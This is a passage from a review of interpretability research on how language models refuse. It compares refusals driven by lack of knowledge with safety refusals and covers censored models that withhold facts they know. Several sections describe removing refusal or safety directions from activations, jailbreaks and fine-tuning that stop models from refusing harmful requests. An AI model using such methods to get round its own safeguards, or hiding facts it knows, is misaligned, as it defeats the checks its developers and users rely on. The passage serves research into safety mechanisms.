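Models trained to avoid politically sensitive subjects are a better test of stored facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) introduces 90 questions on subjects that Chinese models censor, along with the facts a truthful reply would mention. The models sometimes stated those facts when asked repeatedly, so they had the knowledge even though they often withheld it.

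Frank reports that GLM-Z1-9B gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused some questions on the same subjects, including the Tiananmen protests and Hong Kong. The language of the question therefore affected whether the model would state facts that it had in its weights. Weaker recall in Chinese seems unlikely to explain this, because it would probably produce vaguer or less accurate answers rather than refusals confined to censored subjects.

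Interventions on censored models give less clear evidence. Frank removed a direction for political sensitivity from four models and reports that three of them, GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini, then answered accurately. That would mean the ban and the facts were separable. But fully accurate replies rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, and partly accurate ones from 5 to 7. These models had refused just 4% to 10% of sensitive questions before the intervention, so there was little withheld knowledge to release.

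Qwen3-8B refused more often, about 24% of the time, and the separation failed in this model. With the direction removed, it stopped refusing but replaced the Tiananmen protests with Pearl Harbor. It named the wrong event in 39% of replies and the wrong date in another 20%, and only 1% were accurate. Frank concludes that the ban and the facts about the subject are entangled in this model. The force of the intervention could have caused some of the damage, since 19% of the replies were incoherent, but removing a safety direction from the same model produced no wrong events.

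The best evidence that models withhold facts stored in their weights comes from comparing what they say under different conditions. Evidence from their internals is strongest when the prompt supplies the options.

### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

To withhold a forbidden answer, a model has to at least register that the request is forbidden and then decline. For a time, researchers often treated these two steps as one. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues reported that removing a certain direction from models' activations largely stopped them from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The researchers had found the direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, so it was natural to assume that it represented harm.

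Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that the refusal direction mostly represents refusing. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two positions in the prompt: the last token of the user's request, and the last token of the markers that close the user's turn and open the model's. The model can draw on the whole request at both positions.

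Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, which makes the two properties hard to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore looked at mistakes. Llama 3, for instance, refused to answer "What's the easiest way to sever my employment with a company?", and all three models accepted some requests that really were harmful. For each mistake, the researchers calculated:

score = similarity to the average refused harmful request − similarity to the average accepted harmless request

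The score uses cosine similarity, and a positive score means the request is closer to the harmful group. At the last token of the request, harmless requests that the model went on to refuse were mostly closer to the harmless group, and harmful requests that it accepted were mostly closer to the harmful group. A few tokens later the pattern reversed, and the position of these requests matched whether the model refused or accepted them.

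Zhao and colleagues then extracted a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. In the other two models, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. The researchers suggest that the harm signal influences whether a model refuses but is not always enough to cause a refusal.

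The harmfulness and refusal directions can both cause refusals, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which they would lead to different replies. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, "No" is the correct reply, and it is also the kind of word that begins a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore altered the model's judgment of the request, while the refusal direction pushed it towards negative wording. The angle between the directions could not have shown this difference on its own.

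How often does a model judge a request correctly and still respond wrongly? Zhao and colleagues also used their score as a detector of harmful requests, and its accuracy on the mistakes gives an idea:

| Model | Refused but harmless: score says harmless | Accepted but harmful: score says harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

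When these models refuse harmless requests, they mostly still represent those requests internally as harmless. The evidence is less clear when they accept harmful ones. In Llama 3 and Qwen2, over 40% of the harmful requests that the model accepted were not represented internally as harmful, so the model may have misjudged them. Zhao and colleagues present their work as proof that the separation exists in some models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and caution that larger ones may differ.

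Two further observations fit the separation. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score high. Fine-tuning that made the models accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness scores, so it mainly altered something other than the judgment of harm.

This evidence concerns steps within safety refusal, however, and does not directly test how models handle ignorance. It may even support the rival view. Zhao and colleagues extracted separate directions for different kinds of harm and found that the harmfulness directions varied but the refusal directions were much alike. In Qwen2, the refusal direction for hateful and violent requests had an average similarity of 0.89 to those for other categories, compared with 0.6 for the harmfulness direction. Many judgments of harm therefore seem to lead to one way of refusing,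 and a signal that the model lacks a fact could lead to it too.

### Comparing ignorance with prohibition

*Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, compares the two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. It uses difference-in-means on contrasting pairs of prompts to derive a safety direction and a knowledge-refusal direction. The cosine similarity between them averaged 0.049 across the model's layers and never exceeded 0.183, and the two directions were strongest at different depths. In checks on two other models, the similarity was −0.039 in Qwen3-8B and 0.123 in Gemma-2-9B, measured at the layer where the safety direction was strongest.

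These values are small. The largest is well above what two random directions would give, but it still means that only about 3% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Other researchers found more overlap using different models and prompts. Son and colleagues found that the two kinds of refusal share a dominant direction, and Itai and colleagues found that they partly share one.

Even if Aaliyan's numbers are right, they may not mark a boundary between knowledge and permission. Frank compared a safety direction with the direction for political censorship, which is also a matter of permission, and in four of five models the similarity never exceeded 0.07. The directions for two prohibitions can evidently be as dissimilar as those for a prohibition and a gap in knowledge. These directions may differ mainly because the prompts used to find them are about different things.

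Aaliyan's stronger evidence comes from an experiment that removed one direction at a time and measured both kinds of refusal. Removing the safety direction reduced safety refusals from 0.98 to 0.16 in the setting where it had the greatest effect. The model still declined about as often as before when it lacked the knowledge to answer. Those refusals went from 0.82 to 0.88, a change small enough to be chance.

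This result rules out the simplest shared mechanism, in which a single direction produces both kinds of refusal. Heavier safety training can't explain the result either, because the safety refusals were the ones that failed.

Two other explanations remain. The model may have several routes to "I don't know", as Hochman and colleagues found it often does for facts, so that losing one makes little difference. Or the direction that Aaliyan removed may have represented whether a request was harmful, rather than the decision to decline. Zhao and colleagues' results make this plausible, since a difference between harmful and harmless prompts can capture either. A shared stage that produces both kinds of refusal could then have stayed intact, missing only its harm signal, and questions the model could not answer would still have triggered it.

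The case for separation would be stronger if Aaliyan had also shown the reverse effect, in which the model starts inventing answers but still refuses harmful requests. Removing the knowledge-refusal direction had only weak effects, so the finding is a single dissociation. A linear probe distinguished the two groups of knowledge prompts with perfect accuracy on held-out examples, but as with Liu and colleagues' hidden letters, the model may not act on that information.

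Aaliyan's result may partly reflect the kind of direction used, a difference between group averages. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined knowledge refusals in Qwen3-1.7B, nearly all of which opened with a remark about the model's knowledge cutoff. A trained probe detected that opening, while a difference between group averages reflected the subjects of the questions and how recent they were. If the same thing happened in Llama-3.1-8B, removing the direction would have removed information about topics and left the decision to decline largely intact. The low cosine similarity would also be weaker evidence that knowledge and permission are separate.

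### What a two-way result looks like

Researchers have come closer to a double dissociation between two kinds of refusal that are both about permission. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B on harmful requests and on questions about the model's own instructions, such as "What is your system prompt?" The unmodified model refused every prompt of both kinds. When they removed features associated with harmful requests, the model refused only 55% of those requests but still refused all the questions about itself. When they instead removed features associated with questions about the model, it refused 35% of those questions and 95% of the harmful requests.

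Taken at face value, the results show that neither refusal is just a more fragile version of the other. Aaliyan's experiment could not establish this for knowledge and safety. The numbers are rough because each group had only 10 to 20 prompts. The separation was also less clean near the end of the network, where removing the harm features weakened both kinds of refusal. Khindkar and Povarova take this as a sign that late layers deal with the language of refusing more than with the type of request.

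The fall to 35% in their second result was measured by a program that looked for refusal phrases. When a language model judged the same replies, outright refusals had dropped only from 65% to 40%, and most of the difference had become evasive answers that still disclosed very little, so the intervention had mostly changed how the model declined. Counting phrases would be just as risky in a test of knowledge refusal, because a model that stops writing "I don't know" may have started inventing answers, or may just be avoiding the question in other words.

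## The view that one refusal mechanism serves both

On the shared-mechanism view, the invented film and the forbidden recipe set off different signals, but both signals feed a common decision not to answer. One reason to expect this is that developers teach a model most of its refusals late in training, when they turn it into an assistant, and teach it to begin both kinds with similar words. The model might well learn to use one mechanism for both.

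### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the mechanism behind "I don't know" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement network that uses 30 million features in place of the model's MLP neurons. For a given prompt, they diagrammed which features promoted or suppressed others. They then changed the same features in the real model to check whether the effects matched the diagram.

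The main example Lindsey and colleagues give is a made-up person, Michael Batkin. Without the usual chat format, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", a reasonable continuation. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, Haiku apologized and said it could find no record of such a person. A group of features that the researchers call "can't answer" produced the apology. Features that respond to nearly any chat between a human and an assistant activated this group directly, which suggests that the model tends not to answer by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened that tendency.

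The name of Michael Jordan, the basketball player, overrode this default by activating "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, so the model could write "Basketball". Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found similar features for known and unknown entities.

The interventions mostly fit this account. In the Batkin prompt, the model had a 99.7% probability of beginning a refusal. Boosting the "known answer" features cut this to 9%, and the most likely reply became "Chess". In the Jordan prompt, boosting the "can't answer" features raised the probability of a refusal to 54%, ahead of "Basketball" at 34%. But boosting the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt never caused a refusal, even at strengths that broke the model. The changes that worked were also very large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude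 that they had found only part of the mechanism, and say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

The same circuit can explain some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it replied that it could not name one with confidence. Karpathy's name, unlike Batson's, had weakly activated some of the "known answer" features. Haiku declined to name a Karpathy paper when the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough. Boosting them in the Batson prompt led it to credit him with a nonexistent book on business ethics.

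The check therefore seems to depend on whether the name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model has the fact. The model could make the same mistake when asked about a little-known film by a famous director.

### Whether harmful requests reach the same features

A single default refusal could serve both cases, though Lindsey and colleagues' diagrams do not show one doing so. The refusal would stay on when the model didn't know the answer, because nothing would turn it off, and a prohibition could keep it on even when the model did know.

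*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces a refusal to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. Features for the danger of mixing the chemicals activated a group of "harmful request" features. These led to a group of "Assistant should refuse" features, and then to features for writing "I" at the start of a refusal. The "can't answer" features that were central to the Batkin example do not appear in this chain.

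| | Unfamiliar name | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Features for a chat with an assistant, plus an unfamiliar name | Features for a chat with an assistant, plus a specific danger |
| Features in between | "Can't answer" | "Harmful request", then "Assistant should refuse" |
| What prevents the refusal | Features for a known name or answer | No equivalent in the diagram |
| First word of the reply | "I" | "I" |

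The two routes start and end in the same places, but this is weak evidence of a common mechanism. They start at chat features, which are active in any chat. They end at the same word because Haiku's developers trained it to begin refusals with "I apologize", and the researchers traced both circuits back from the first word of that phrase.

Different labels don't prove the routes are separate either, because people assign the labels, and Lindsey and colleagues describe the boundaries between the groups in the harm chain as fuzzy. They tested each circuit only on its own prompts. To find out whether the routes meet, someone would have to suppress the "can't answer" features during a harmful request, or the "Assistant should refuse" features during a question about Batkin.

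The route from harmful requests to refusal shows how a shared mechanism could form. Many features respond to particular dangers, and they feed a smaller set that responds to harmful requests in general. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns about many distinct harms from ordinary text, and that fine-tuning later connects them to trigger refusals. Fine-tuning could connect unfamiliar names to the same general set, but their evidence shows this convergence only for harms. The features that mattered most across 200 harmful prompts also fell loosely into several groups, which they take as a sign that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

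At least one feature seems specific to harm, and it would be of little use when a model declines a question because it doesn't know the answer, such as who directed an invented film. A November 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, studied multiple-choice questions with a harmful purpose added. When the model withheld the right answer, a "refuse and redirect" feature disrupted the attention heads that normally pick out the correct option, so they gave similar attention to right and wrong options. The same feature was active in ordinary conversations when the model detected harm and offered an alternative.

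The Haiku findings therefore describe in detail how the model refuses when it lacks knowledge, and they identify a plausible site for a shared gate, but they provide no direct evidence that refusals of prohibited requests use that gate.

### A direct comparison with matched questions

Son and colleagues make the strongest case for a shared mechanism because they compared both kinds of refusal in the same models, using matched sets of four prompts. Their instructions for writing the controls include an example that begins "How can I find the phone number for" and ends in four ways:

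| | Question to decline | Control to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character from a novel called *The Lost City* | The Library of Congress |
| Safety | A named person who lives in the user's building | The management office of the user's building |

GPT-4o-mini wrote 600 pairs of questions that models should decline, covering 20 subjects such as personal data, official documents and medical or legal advice. Filtering with fixed rules and GPT-5 left 384 pairs. GPT-4o-mini then wrote the controls, and 269 complete sets passed further checks. Son and colleagues ran these sets through all six models in the study and kept the 213 in which every model declined both questions in the pair and answered both controls. People also reviewed 75 sets and agreed closely with the automatic judgments (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

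Three of the models were the standard assistant versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Their developers had taught them the two kinds of refusal at different stages and with different data, so a difference between the refusals might only reflect that history. Son and colleagues therefore trained a second version of each model on both kinds of refusal with the same procedure. They taught knowledge refusals with CRaFT, which trains a model to decline when it would probably be wrong, and safety refusals with FalseReject, which also trains a model to accept harmless requests that sound dangerous.

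The order of training made a large difference. For Llama, the results were:

| Training | General knowledge test | Trivia answered correctly | Trivia declined | Harmless requests declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 62.9% | 63.1% | 17.2% | 26.4% |
| Knowledge only | 65.5% | 51.6% | 39.7% | 59.6% |
| Safety only | 57.4% | 48.5% | 32.3% | 12.4% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 61.8% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 15.2% |
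| Safety, then knowledge | 46.6% | 42.2% | 49.5% | 74.8% |

Son and colleagues used the models trained on knowledge first and safety second, because these declined when they should without losing much general ability. They suggest that safety training, when it comes first, suppresses answers so broadly that later knowledge training cannot make the refusals selective. The results in the table may have a simpler explanation, at least for Llama. Knowledge training alone more than doubled the share of harmless requests that the model declined. Safety training could undo this if it came afterwards, because FalseReject targets that mistake, but not if it came first.

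These spillovers are some evidence for a shared mechanism. Safety training alone raised the share of trivia questions the models declined from 17% to 32% in Llama, from 25% to 40% in Qwen and from 12% to 42% in Gemma. General damage probably explains part of the rise, especially in Gemma, whose score on the general knowledge test fell by nearly 15 points. That explanation is less convincing for Qwen, which lost under 2 points. Knowledge training had a less consistent effect on harmless requests. Refusals rose in Llama and Qwen but fell in Gemma, which had declined 83% of these requests to begin with.

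### What the two refusals have in common

Son and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction for each kind of refusal at each layer and measured the cosine similarity between the two directions. The similarity peaked between a quarter and halfway through the layers and stayed high afterwards. They also trained a probe to tell one kind of refusal from its controls and tested it on the other kind, where guessing would be right half the time.

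| Model | Peak cosine similarity | Probe trained on safety, tested on knowledge | Probe trained on knowledge, tested on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.794 | 0.847 | 0.589 |
| Llama, retrained | 0.745 | 0.854 | 0.631 |
| Qwen | 0.789 | 0.805 | 0.580 |
| Qwen, retrained | 0.750 | 0.847 | 0.597 |
| Gemma | 0.711 | 0.859 | 0.586 |
| Gemma, retrained | 0.699 | 0.863 | 0.595 |

Cosines of 0.7 to 0.8 are far above chance and show a large overlap between the two directions. The overlap is as clear in the original models as in the retrained ones, so Son and colleagues' training did not create it. It also appears in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B (0.781) and Gemma-3-12B (0.721). Son and colleagues also report that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between them, but this figure can be calculated from the cosine, so it adds no new evidence.

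In a more informative test, the researchers trained one probe to distinguish all refused prompts from all controls, and another to distinguish knowledge refusals from safety refusals. They scored each probe by how reliably it ranked one group above the other, and compared the scores with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. The refusal probe beat its shuffled version by about 0.45, close to the maximum possible if shuffled labels give chance performance. The probe for the type of refusal beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11. At the end of the prompt, the model's activations therefore indicated whether it would refuse much more clearly than they indicated the type of refusal.

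The two kinds of refused prompt may look alike only because they share templates, not because both are refused. Son and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing activations before any subtraction. They found that the two controls resembled each other more than the two kinds of refused prompt did, at every layer of all six models. This doesn't exclude templates as the explanation, because shared templates alone would also make the controls at least as similar as the refused prompts.

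The subtraction is a better safeguard because a refused prompt and its control share a template, so most of the template's effect cancels out. The effects of other differences between them remain. In the phone-number example, both controls replace a person with an institution, because GPT-4o-mini had instructions to favor public institutions and official sources when it wrote controls of either kind. The common direction may therefore partly represent the difference between an individual and a public body. Son and colleagues found a similar overlap in Qwen3.5-9B (0.756) with 125 matched examples based on XSTest, an existing set of safety prompts. This makes it less likely that the overlap comes from the original 213 sets, but the problem would remain if the new controls also favored institutions.

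### Commit, then specify

Son and colleagues call their account *commit-then-specify*. The model first commits to refusing, through a component that both kinds of refusal share. Later layers specify the reason, which is uncertainty in one case and a rule in the other. This would explain why the two refusals read alike even though they have different causes.

The evidence for the later stage comes mainly from what remained of the knowledge direction after the researchers removed the common part. They took this remainder from the last layer and measured how far each kind of refusal moved the activations along it. The movement was near zero through most of the network, but in the final layers knowledge refusals moved the activations one way and safety refusals moved them the other. A split in the last layer is guaranteed, because the researchers had defined the remainder as what distinguished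 the two refusals there. The informative result is the lack of a split in earlier layers, and it largely held when they took the remainder from other layers.

They also translated the retrained Llama model's last-layer directions into words. The common direction favored words such as "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure". The contrast between the two refusals had words such as "presently" on the knowledge side and "illegal" and "privacy" on the safety side. The last layers therefore seem to contribute much of the wording that distinguishes the two kinds of refusal.

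Steering had similar results. When Son and colleagues added either direction while a model read a control prompt of either kind, the model declined more often. The effect was strong in the retrained Llama, moderate in Qwen and weak in Gemma. Adding only the knowledge-specific remainder shifted the stated reason for refusing toward a lack of information, and adding only the safety-specific one shifted it toward a concern about harm. Son and colleagues illustrate this shift with a single matched pair of prompts. On a larger scale, Joad and colleagues also found that the most common type of refusal in steered replies varied with the direction they used.

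A case from outside these experiments also hints at a shared mechanism. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary notes, reports that Haiku declined a harmless question and then said the problem was a forbidden request, which nobody had made.

The "commit-then-specify" account is more plausible if the reason for a refusal acts twice, first by triggering the refusal and later by shaping its wording. In all 213 sets, the models declined the refused prompts but answered controls that differed only slightly, so they must have detected something about the invented character or the private phone number before committing to refuse. In the ordinary case, then, the model can't be deciding before it has a reason, as the name can suggest. Son and colleagues' own results support the two-step version, because the difference between the two probe transfers is already present in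 early layers.

The order of the two stages is also less clear than the name implies. Son and colleagues found that the attention heads contributing most to the common direction were concentrated in the last fifth of the network in the retrained Llama and Qwen models, close to where the type-specific signals appear. In Gemma, they were spread over the early and middle layers. The directions for the two refusals line up before the last fifth of the network, so the late heads may reinforce a commitment that other components have already produced. But in Llama and Qwen, part of what Son and colleagues call the commitment seems to arise at about the same depth as the specification.

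### A decision to decline, or the first words of an apology

Son and colleagues included only prompts that every model refused and controls that every model answered in the final dataset, so that each prompt would reliably show the behavior they wanted to study. A refused prompt therefore differed from its control in two ways. It gave a reason to decline, and the model was about to write a refusal. The common direction could represent either difference.

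The common direction was found in activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at this point mostly track whether the model will refuse, not whether the request is harmful. This makes it more likely that the common direction reflects the coming refusal, so it is weak evidence about whether the model represents ignorance and prohibition in similar ways.

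This need not be a problem for the shared-mechanism view. A representation of the coming refusal, present before the model has written anything, might be the common decision that the view predicts, or it might only be preparation for writing "I'm sorry". Even two separate mechanisms would have to converge somewhere if both led to the same opening words. The words that the common direction favored, "sorry" and "regret", fit this second explanation. The two refusals are most alike in the early and middle layers, which counts against it, because preparation for a particular word should be strongest near the end of the network. But a difference between people and institutions would plausibly show up in those layers too.

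The 56 sets that Son and colleagues dropped in the last filtering step could help settle this. In each of them, at least one model answered a question it should have declined or declined one it should have answered. If the common direction is active even when a model invents a phone number for a fictional character, it represents something about the question. If it is active only when the model declines, it represents either the decision to decline or the wording of the reply. Separating the decision from the wording would take prompts whose proper answer opens with regret but isn't a refusal, such as "Did the *Titanic* complete its first voyage?", which could be answered "Unfortunately, no".

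### Why the transfer is lopsided

Probes trained on safety refusals worked well on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals did only slightly better than guessing on safety refusals. The difference was 0.22 to 0.27 in every model. It also appeared in the two newer models, in the XSTest set and in models trained in the opposite order, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more heavily on the shared component, while knowledge refusals depend more on later processing that is specific to them.

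The explanation is less secure than the result, because a probe consists of a direction and a cut-off, and either can fail to transfer. Suppose both refusals used exactly the same direction, but knowledge refusals moved further along it:

- Knowledge controls score 0 and knowledge refusals score 10, so a probe trained on them puts its cut-off at 5.
- Safety controls score 0 and safety refusals score 4, so a probe trained on them puts its cut-off at 2.
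- The safety probe classifies every knowledge prompt correctly, because 0 is below 2 and 10 is above it.
- The knowledge probe places every safety prompt below 5 and calls them all answerable. It is right about half of them, no better than guessing.

This toy model has a fully shared direction and no type-specific component, but it produces an even more lopsided transfer than the real models. Real activations are messier, but one of Son and colleagues' results suggests that something similar happens in them. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of refusal reached an accuracy of 0.95 to 0.96 for knowledge but only 0.82 to 0.86 for safety, so knowledge refusals are further from their controls. In four of the six models, the safety probe was slightly more accurate on knowledge prompts than on the safety prompts it was trained for.

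A measure that doesn't depend on the cut-off would separate the two explanations. One such measure is how often the knowledge probe scores a refused safety prompt higher than a safety control. If it nearly always did, the lopsided transfer would be a matter of scale, and the case for a shared direction would be stronger. If it did so about half the time, the probe would have learned something that safety refusals lack. Son and colleagues report cross-type transfer as accuracy, which cannot distinguish these cases.

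### Whether ordinary refusals take this route

Steering a model's refusals with a direction does not show that its ordinary refusals depend on that direction. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) tested both adding and removing directions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, a single direction was enough to control safety refusals in both tests. But the paper computed directions in three ways and found that distinct directions could control refusals about equally well.

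*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports an experiment that disrupted refusals of 64 harmful prompts and then restored the activations along one refusal direction. This recovered 94% of the lost tendency to refuse, but the paper explicitly does not claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

Son and colleagues made models refuse more by adding directions, but removing the common direction is a sharper test of the shared-mechanism view. If both kinds of refusal pass through a common commitment, removing that direction should weaken both. When Son and colleagues removed the attention heads that contributed most to it, the activations moved back along the direction more than when they removed random heads. They measured only this change in the activations, not whether the models went on to answer. The closest behavioral evidence counts against a shared mechanism. When Aaliyan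 removed a safety direction from Llama-3.1-8B, safety refusals fell sharply and knowledge refusals stayed about the same. However, that direction was almost at right angles to the one for ignorance, so the experiment may have left most of any common component in place.

Wang and colleagues' other result is a problem for the idea that every refusal uses the same mechanism. They told the models to refuse all requests, then asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. The directions that controlled safety refusals did not reliably control these instructed ones. General refusal directions did no better, even when the researchers used five at once. The method may partly explain this, because they computed the general directions from complete replies but the safety directions from prompts alone. A model told to refuse may also be relying mostly on its general ability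 to follow instructions, and little on what it learned in safety training. The furniture shop's ban on pancake recipes is this sort of instruction, so even a mechanism that handled both ignorance and harm might play little part in enforcing it.

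## The view that recognising a problem and refusing are poorly connected

The separate-mechanisms and shared-mechanism views disagree about how many mechanisms produce refusals. On the poor-connection view, it matters more whether information about a problem reaches any of these mechanisms. For example, a model asked who directed *The Tin Lighthouse of Varna* might represent the film as unfamiliar and still name a director. If this happens often, the division between detecting that a question has no good answer and acting on that information is more important than the difference between ignorance and prohibition.

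Du and Hu (2026) make the strongest case for this view in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*. They study what they call structurally impossible questions, which break a formal rule, for example by dividing by zero or calling a text method on a number in Python. Anyone who knows the rules can check that such a question has no valid answer, whereas questions about invented films or obscure people leave some doubt about what the model has learned.

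### Reading impossibility from the activations

Du and Hu used 800 pairs of mathematics questions in 16 categories and 800 pairs of Python questions in eight. Both questions in a pair involve the same operation, but only one has a valid result. The impossible and answerable questions are about equally long, and every prompt begins with "Answer concisely".

They ran these prompts through 11 instruction-tuned models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model they chose a layer, read the activation at the end of the prompt, and did the following:

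1. They found the 100 directions along which answerable prompts vary most and removed them from every activation. These directions mostly reflect topic and phrasing.
2. From what was left, they computed a difference-in-means direction between the impossible and the answerable prompts in half of the data. This is the impossibility direction.
3. They scored each prompt in the other half by its cosine similarity to this direction.

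The scores were summarized by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen impossible prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answerable one. If three impossible prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and three answerable ones score 5, 2 and 1, the impossible prompt scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

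The average AUC was 0.939 across the 22 combinations of model and question set, and the lowest was 0.841. When Du and Hu used the direction to tell impossible problems from answerable ones, the AUC was 0.96, but it was 0.61 for telling hard answerable problems from easy ones, so the direction doesn't simply track difficulty.

### From cot(−540°) to 0

One of Du and Hu's examples asks for the cotangent of −540°. The cotangent of an angle is its cosine divided by its sine. Adding two full turns to −540° gives 180°, so:

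cot(−540°) = cos(180°) / sin(180°) = −1 / 0

The expression is undefined, but a model may reply that it equals 0. According to Du and Hu, the activation at the end of the prompt already lies towards the impossible side. If this information controlled the reply, the model would write "undefined". Instead, it produces a number, as it would for any other trigonometry question.

The example is not ideal, because undefined trigonometric expressions are among the categories that the method detects least well. In an earlier run with eight models, their AUC was between 0.67 and 0.87, while for division by zero it was at least 0.97 in every model. Perhaps this is because the model has to work out the sine before it can notice the division by zero. The wrong answer could also come from confusing two functions. The tangent of −540° is 0, so a model that mistook the expression for a tangent would give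 the same answer without registering a problem. A model that wrote a number for 84 ÷ 0 would be a better example, because it almost certainly represents the problem in that case.

### How close recognition is to refusal

Du and Hu also compared the impossibility direction with the direction for safety refusal. Following Arditi and colleagues, they computed the refusal direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.087, and no combination of model and question set exceeded 0.130. If the 100 shared components are not removed, the average rises to 0.240. Du and Hu conclude that the models register impossibility, but that the mechanism trained to refuse harmful requests is not aligned to use this information.

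However, two directions can have a small cosine similarity and still be well connected. A model can have one direction for recognizing a problem and another for refusing, with later layers turning the first into the second. Zhao and colleagues found an average similarity of about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2, a model that refuses most harmful requests. Du and Hu's result shows that recognizing impossibility and refusing harmful requests don't share a single direction, but it leaves open whether one can lead to the other.

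A low value could also arise just because harmful requests and impossible sums are about different things. To address this, Du and Hu built a third direction from impossible prompts alone. They compared the prompts where the model acknowledged the problem, for example by calling the expression undefined, with those where it answered anyway.

| Directions compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
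| Impossibility and safety refusal | 0.087 |
| Impossibility and acknowledging the problem | 0.40 |
| Acknowledging the problem and safety refusal | 0.08 |

The figure of 0.40 comes from three models, with values ranging from 0.16 to 0.59. Du and Hu describe this as partial alignment. The figure may be an underestimate, because each behavior direction came from only about 50 prompts. Averages over so few prompts are noisy, and in a space with thousands of dimensions, noise tends to pull a cosine towards 0.

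Without any intervention, the four models that Du and Hu examined most closely acknowledged the problem in just under half of their usable replies to the impossible prompts behind these directions (184 of 386). Recognition therefore seems to affect the reply, but unreliably.

None of these replies was an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer". Du and Hu take this as further evidence that recognition doesn't lead to refusal. But "undefined" is the correct answer to cot(−540°). A model that writes it has answered the question, so there is little reason to expect the mechanism for refusing harmful requests to be involved. The invented film is different because the best reply is to decline or to point out that the film doesn't seem to exist.

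### Changing the reply by steering

Du and Hu then tested whether the impossibility direction affects what models write. They added it while a model replied to answerable prompts, to see whether the model would start to describe valid questions as invalid. They also subtracted it on impossible prompts that the model had handled correctly, to see whether it would start to answer them. In each case they counted only prompts where the model had originally given the kind of reply they were trying to change, and compared the result with a random direction of the same size:

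effect = share of replies changed by the impossibility direction − share changed by the random direction

The largest effects, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Mathematics: valid question called invalid | Mathematics: impossible question answered | Code: valid question called invalid | Code: impossible question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
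| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Ten of the 16 effects reached Du and Hu's threshold of 30 points, ranging from 33 to 52. Mistral-7B was the only model above the threshold in all four tests. In most of the weaker cases, stronger steering made the replies collapse into repetition or nonsense before many of them had changed.

These results complicate the claim that recognising a problem and refusing are poorly connected. Steering along the impossibility direction had more effect than steering along a random direction, so the direction does influence behavior. Subtracting it also made models answer impossible questions they had previously handled well, which suggests that their correct replies depended on it to some extent. The connection seems too weak or inconsistent to determine the reply every time. In the four combinations where both interventions reached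 the threshold, adding the direction took two to four times as much strength as subtracting it.

Steering changed whether the model acknowledged a problem, but it produced almost no explicit refusals. Phrases such as "I cannot" and "I do not know" became at most five points more common in 47 of the 48 comparisons where Du and Hu could measure this. The steering direction therefore does not just make the model more likely to use refusal phrases.

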